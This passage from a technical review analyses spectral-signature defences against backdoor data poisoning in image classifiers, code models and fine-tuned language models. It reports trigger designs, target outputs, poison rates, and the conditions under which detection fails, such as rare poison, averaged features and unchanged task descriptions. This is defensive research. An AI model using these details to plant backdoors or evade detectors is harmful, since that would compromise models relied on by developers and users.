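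The detection rates and the shares of clean images deleted together imply that the method deleted half of the training data in each of these tests. Deleting half at random would have found 50% of the poison, so the detection rates are less impressive than they look, and the results at the higher level are worse than chance. Even at the lower level, finding 89.2% of 2,500 blended images leaves 270 behind, many more than the attack needs.

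In the Tiny ImageNet tests, poisoning 10% of the dataset puts 10,000 poisoned images in a target class with about 450 clean ones. The method deletes half of that class, or 5,225 images. If every clean image scored higher than every poisoned one, it would delete all 450 clean images and 4,775 poisoned ones, which is 47.8% of the poison. *PSBD* reports that figure for five of the six attacks at this level, and 48.0% for the other. So almost all the images left in the target class were apparently poisoned.

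SPECTRE's detection rate on the same data is 52.2%, which the paper counts as a failure. This is the rate it would achieve if all 5,225 images it deleted from the class were poisoned. Its ranking therefore seems to have been nearly perfect, and the rest of the poison remained because of the limit on how many images it could delete. A low detection rate can result from that limit as well as from poor scores.

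### The cost in clean data

Qi and colleagues also ran the method on CIFAR-10 with no poisoned images. It deleted 15.0% of the images, the share it removes when a defender assumes 500 are poisoned, and test accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.9%. The table adds results from the ResNet-18 tests.

| Test | Clean images deleted | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20, no poison | 15.0% | 92.0% → 90.9% |
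| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, no poison | 15.0% | 94.1% → 91.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, sample-specific noise | 28.7% | 93.7% → 90.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, warping | 48.0% | 93.0% → 87.4% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18, no poison | 39.1% | 97.0% → 94.8% |

Losing 15% of the data cost the larger network 2.8 percentage points, which increased its errors by almost half, from 5.9% to 8.7%.

When the defender correctly assumes a small amount of poison, the method does much less harm. In the main comparison, with 150 poisoned images, it deleted between 4.2% and 4.4% of the clean data, and accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points in five of the six attacks. In the sixth, the input-dependent attack, accuracy fell from 91.8% to 86.1%. The amount of data deleted can't explain this drop, because it was about the same in all six. Some of the networks averaged for that attack may have been trained without flips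 and shifts, which usually lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10.

SPECTRE, which deletes images from only one class, removed 1.5% of the clean dataset, and the ResNet-20's accuracy fell by 0.4 points.

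## Does the method work on code and other data?

Algorithm 1 was designed for image classifiers, which have a fixed set of labels and an obvious late layer to take features from, but models that write text about source code have neither. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020) adapted the method to code in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, and most later work on code follows their version. They trained networks to predict a function's name from its code, using about 490,000 examples in Java and 408,000 in Python.

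The triggers were dead code, lines that never run and so don't change what a function does. A fixed trigger inserted the same line into every poisoned function, which would print "fail" if a random number between 0 and 1 was negative. A grammatical trigger inserted a different line each time, generated at random from a small set of rules. Some attacks made the network name every triggered function "create entry", while others made it add "new" before the correct name.

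### Treating the whole dataset as one class

A function's name is a sequence of words, so the defender has no short list of labels to go through. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi therefore treat the whole training set as one class, with one mean and one ranking. The defender deletes 1.5 times the assumed amount of poison once, rather than once per class, and so loses much less clean data. Contamination also stays low, because poison that makes up 5% of the dataset is 5% of its only class. On CIFAR-10, the same share of the dataset would be a third of the target class.

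The disadvantage is that pooling functions of every kind makes the clean examples vary more. The direction of greatest variation may then reflect differences among clean functions rather than the difference between clean and poisoned ones, as in the earlier example with two pooled classes.

If all the poisoned examples have the same output, a simpler check might find them. Poisoning 5% of the Java data adds about 26,000 functions called "create entry", which a defender could notice by counting names. Attacks that only add "new" to a function's name would be harder to find this way.

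### Which numbers describe a program?

These networks have an encoder, which turns the code into vectors, and a decoder, which writes the name word by word. For each word, the decoder computes a context vector, an average of the encoder's vectors that gives more weight to the parts of the code most relevant to that word. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi compared using the encoder's final output with using the context vectors. Since a function has several context vectors, they took the highest score among them as the function's outlier score.

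The experiments used a sequence model, which reads code as a string of words, and code2seq, which reads it as a set of paths through a tree showing how the program's parts fit together. The table gives the Java results, with each cell showing the share of the poison deleted, then the attack success rate after retraining. Before the defence, the "create entry" attacks succeeded at least 93% of the time. The "new" attacks succeeded 26% to 29% of the time with 5% poison and 59% to 70% with 10%.

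| Attack | Poison | Sequence model, encoder output | Sequence model, context vectors | code2seq, encoder output | code2seq, context vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "create entry", fixed | 1% | 99.6% / 0% | 0% / 99.9% | 0% / 92.2% | 64.5% / 88.6% |
| "create entry", fixed | 5% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 17.6% / 97.8% | 96.9% / 2.2% |
| "create entry", grammatical | 1% | 3.9% / 97.6% | 0% / 98.0% | 0% / 93.9% | 34.2% / 92.8% |
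| "create entry", grammatical | 5% | 99.9% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 6.0% / 97.9% | 96.0% / 31.6% |
| "new", fixed | 5% | 48.2% / 24.9% | 99.8% / 0% | 12.9% / 26.2% | 96.7% / 2.9% |
| "new", fixed | 10% | 97.2% / 0.4% | 98.6% / 0% | 31.9% / 65.3% | 97.7% / 20.3% |
| "new", grammatical | 5% | 98.6% / 0% | 6.7% / 26.6% | 4.1% / 26.5% | 93.0% / 2.9% |
| "new", grammatical | 10% | 99.0% / 0% | 93.7% / 16.0% | 27.1% / 61.2% | 97.6% / 0.1% |

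The encoder output usually worked better for the sequence model, but it failed every time for code2seq. Code2seq's encoder output is a plain average over all the paths, and a line of dead code probably affects only some of them. Averaging can therefore dilute the trigger's effect, as averaging a channel over an image grid can.

Averaging each function's context vectors had a similar effect. It still found at least 96% of the poison in the "create entry" attacks with 5% poison, but only 4% to 41% in the "new" attacks with 10% poison, in which the trigger affects only one word of the output. Averaging the input words' vectors before the network processed them found at most 3.6% of the poison. Random deletion would have found more, so unprocessed input is as unhelpful for code as raw pixels are for images.

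The method did better on Python. With the encoder output for the sequence model and the context vectors for code2seq, it found at least 84% of the poisoned examples in every attack, even when the backdoor worked only 9% of the time. This differs from the 2018 image experiments, where most of the poisoned examples it missed came from weakly learned backdoors.

### Ten directions instead of one

The other change is to the score. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi take the top k singular vectors and measure how far an example lies from the mean within the space they span:

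s(x) = √((z · v₁)² + … + (z · vₖ)²), where z = R(x) − R̂.

With k = 1, this ranks the examples exactly as Algorithm 1 does. They use a larger k because a code trigger changes the structure of a program, so its effect may be spread over several directions.

In several attacks, the defence detected little of the poison with a single direction and much more with additional ones, especially when there was little poison. Detection didn't improve steadily as the number of directions, k, grew. The choice of k = 10 was a compromise between detection and the amount of computation, and it became customary for code.

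### Is the customary setting a good one?

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* tested this choice on models that summarise Python functions in a sentence. The attacker wanted every triggered function to get the summary "This function is load from the disk safely." The study used fixed, grammatical and adaptive triggers. Adaptive triggers change with the code they are inserted into. Each of the three types was tested in 1%, 5% and 10% of the training data, for a total of nine scenarios.

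The researchers tried 28 settings of the defence in each scenario, or 252 combinations in all, which took 1,260 hours on graphics processors. The settings combined:

- seven values of k (1, 2, 3, 10, 15, 20 and 50);
- features from CodeBERT or CodeT5, two language models pre-trained on code;
- deletion of 10% or 15% of the data.

The table compares attack success after the defence under the best setting for each scenario and under the customary setting, which uses ten directions and deletes 1.5 times as many examples as were actually poisoned. Without a defence, attack success was 100% in every scenario.

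| Trigger | Poison | Customary setting | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 5% | 98.25% | 28.07% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42.11% |
| Grammatical | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Grammatical | 5% | 100% | 4.29% |
| Grammatical | 10% | 100% | 99.02% |
| Adaptive | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 38.95% | 13.68% |

The study reports that the customary setting was suboptimal in six of the nine scenarios, with an average improvement of 41.67 percentage points. By attack success alone, the customary setting was worse in only five, and the average improvement over those five is 50 points. The reported average matches the table only if it includes a sixth scenario with no improvement.

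A defender could not have obtained these improvements, because the researchers chose the best setting by measuring whether each attack still worked after retraining, which requires knowing the trigger. Picking the best of 28 results also favours settings that did well by luck. With 5% poison, the usual setting should delete 7.5% of the data, while every setting in the search deletes at least 10%, so part of the improvement in that case may come from deleting more data.

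The test sets also seem to have been small. The two results for the fixed trigger at 5% match 56 and 16 out of 57, and those for the adaptive trigger at 10% match 37 and 13 out of 95, so differences of a few points between settings mean little. The fall from 100% to 4.29% is too large to be explained by small test sets, and it shows that the features contained a signal that the usual setting missed.

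### The best number of directions depends on the amount of poison

The study averaged attack success over all settings with few directions and all settings with many. The figures after ± give 95% confidence intervals.

| Poison | One to three directions | Ten or more directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.8 ± 3.2% | 10.8 ± 6.8% |
| 5% | 75.9 ± 11.7% | 82.2 ± 10.4% |
| 10% | 90.1 ± 7.9% | 91.7 ± 6.4% |

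With 1% poison, the defence almost always failed when it used fewer than ten directions and usually succeeded when it used ten or more. With more poison, fewer directions did slightly better, but the intervals overlap, and the defence failed in most settings regardless of the number of directions.

The poison's direction probably drops down the ranking as the poison becomes rarer, though the study does not test this. For the same gap between the group means, 1% poison adds about a fifth as much variance as 5% does, and about a ninth as much as 10%. If several kinds of clean variation then exceed it, the top three directions miss the poison, but the top ten may still include it. With more poison, its direction may already be among the top three, so further directions would mainly add clean variation to the score. Hayase and colleagues found that rarer poison could also require many more directions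 on images.

The defence did best against the smallest amount of poison, whereas with images it did worst. The amount of data deleted probably explains much of this. When 1% of the data is poisoned, deleting 10% or 15% removes at least ten times as many examples as there are poisoned ones, so even a fairly poor ranking can work. When 10% is poisoned and 10% is deleted, every deleted example must be a poisoned one for the defence to remove all the poison. Over all scenarios, attack success averaged 78% when the defender deleted 10% of the data and 67% at 15%.

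The study proposes that defenders choose k after working out whether the amount of poison is high or low. On BLEU, a measure of how closely generated text matches a reference, a model trained on data containing 10% poison scored about 26 on poisoned test data, while the original model scored 17.7. An unexpectedly high score could therefore be a warning, but only if the test data contains the same poison and the defender has a trustworthy score for comparison. Counting repeated summaries would be an easier check if one in ten were the same odd sentence.

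### Long functions and the choice of encoder

Average attack success was lower with CodeBERT's features for fixed and grammatical triggers, and with CodeT5's features for adaptive triggers. The size of the difference is uncertain because the averages by encoder come to 89% overall while those by removal budget come to 73%, and both are supposed to cover all 252 combinations.

The researchers also looked at which adaptive-trigger examples the defence missed. With CodeBERT's features and 5% poison, the missed functions averaged 164 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 126 for those it caught. With CodeT5's features, the missed functions were shorter than the caught ones, averaging 44 tokens compared with 59. This suggests that the features partly reflect ordinary properties of code, such as length, which can hide the trigger as pose can in photographs. The defence may miss different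 examples with each encoder, but the study did not combine the two.

### Can a defender avoid retraining for every setting?

Retraining a model for each of 28 settings takes a lot of computation, so researchers often compare settings by the share of the poison deleted. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* compared this measure with another, the share of the remaining data that is clean. It used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, to test how well each measure's ranking of the results matched the ranking by actual attack success. The correlation was 0.761 for the share of the remaining data that is clean and 0.311 for the share of the poison deleted.

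Part of this advantage comes from combining scenarios with different amounts of poison. Missing 5% of the poison leaves roughly 0.05% of the data poisoned if the original share was 1%, and 0.5% if it was 10%, a difference the cleanness measure captures. This result agrees with the image experiments, where the number of poisoned images left predicted the outcome better than the share deleted.

If the amount of poison and the removal budget are fixed, the two measures must rank the settings identically, because deleting another poisoned example improves both. With 1% poison, their correlations were almost equal, at 0.871 and 0.863. But with 5% poison, the study reports 0.569 for cleanness and −0.045 for the share deleted. This gap is hard to explain, since the removal budgets in that comparison vary only between 10% and 15%.

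A defender can't use either measure, because both require knowing which examples are poisoned. Researchers who planted the poison themselves can use them to save computing time. Settings tuned on a practice backdoor may not suit the real attack, and the same is true of a layer chosen that way.

### Larger language models

The same study included a small test on Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a more recent model with 1.5 billion parameters, at a 1% poisoning rate. The test compared using ten directions with using 50, a setting tuned to the attack.

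| Trigger | Attack success, ten directions | Attack success, tuned setting |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 25% | 12.5% |
| Grammatical | 100% | 50% |
| Fixed | 100% | 100% |

All six figures are multiples of one eighth, so they may be based on as few as eight triggered test examples. If so, the improvement for the adaptive trigger is a single example. The reported poison rate in the remaining data implies that the defence deleted more than 90% of the poison in every run. For the fixed trigger, less than 0.1% of the remaining data was poisoned, yet the backdoor still worked every time.

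Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, take a different approach to finding poison in the data used to fine-tune a large language model. For each example, they compute the gradient for the last layer, a matrix that describes how to change that layer's weights to make the example's output more likely. They then find the 16 largest singular values of part of this matrix and give the example a score, which is low if one value dominates and high if they are nearly equal. They found that poisoned examples tend to score higher.

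The method scores each example on its own, so it doesn't need classes or a mean that a large amount of poison could shift. On Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, it found all the poison and reduced attack success to zero in 16 combinations of dataset and attack. It also flagged many clean examples. Judging by the reported accuracy scores, nearly half of the flagged examples on one of the four datasets were clean. The experiments did not compare the method with spectral signatures, and the two have little in common beyond the use of singular values.

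A weaker study, *From Theory to Practice* (2025), used features from a separate text encoder to score the example posts in a language model's prompt. It flagged about 2% of the posts whether 25% or 100% of them had been altered, so even a perfect ranking would have missed nearly all of the altered posts.

### Poison without a trigger

An attacker can also teach a code generator to write insecure programs without a trigger. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) tested an attack that keeps a programming task's description but replaces the secure solution with a vulnerable one. Spectral signatures, activation clustering and a tool that scans code for known weaknesses all had trouble finding the poison in three models.

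This is not surprising for spectral signatures, because the features come from the encoder, which reads only the description. The attacker hasn't changed the description, so the encoder receives the same input for a poisoned example as for its clean version. Features that also depend on the solution might work better. Improta considers the method applicable only to models with both an encoder and a decoder, but the Qwen test used a decoder-only model.

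### Tables of records

Many classifiers work on tables, such as credit records, whose rows mix numbers with categories. Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, tested spectral signatures against their own attack on five datasets of this kind. They poisoned 2% of the data, ran the defence using the true amount, and deleted 1.5 times as many examples as they had poisoned. They chose the conditions they considered least favourable to the attacker, but the defence still failed in more than 75% of cases. It mostly succeeded on the smallest dataset.

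In most cases, the scores in the target class had the same distribution as those in the other classes, so they could not be used to identify which class contained the poison. Tajalli and colleagues used the original method's default settings, so their results don't show whether whitening or using more directions would have helped.

### One signal among several

Some newer systems use the outlier score only to help select suspicious examples. In the federated method of Wehbi and colleagues, clients do not delete the examples flagged by the score and by clustering. They use them only to train the image generators described earlier.

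In tests with between 20% and 40% of clients malicious, the full system reduced attack success on CIFAR-10 from 98.4% to 4.0%, while accuracy fell from 81.7% to 77.9%. Wehbi and colleagues also tested it with each detector switched off. These are averages over their nine CIFAR-10 conditions:

| Version | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 4.0% | 77.9% |
| Without clustering | 5.3% | 77.0% |
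| Without spectral signatures | 5.8% | 70.7% |

The spectral score made little difference to attack success, but accuracy was about seven points higher with it. Wehbi and colleagues suggest that clustering alone selects suspects less precisely, so the generator learns a poorer approximation of the trigger. They did not test a version with neither detector, which would have shown how much removing the backdoor depends on selecting suspects.

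Tamang also combines the two detectors into one score, which adds half of an example's percentile rank by spectral score to half of its clustering flag (0 or 1). Flagged examples score at least 0.5 and unflagged ones at most 0.5, so flagged examples rank first and the spectral score only orders the examples within each group.
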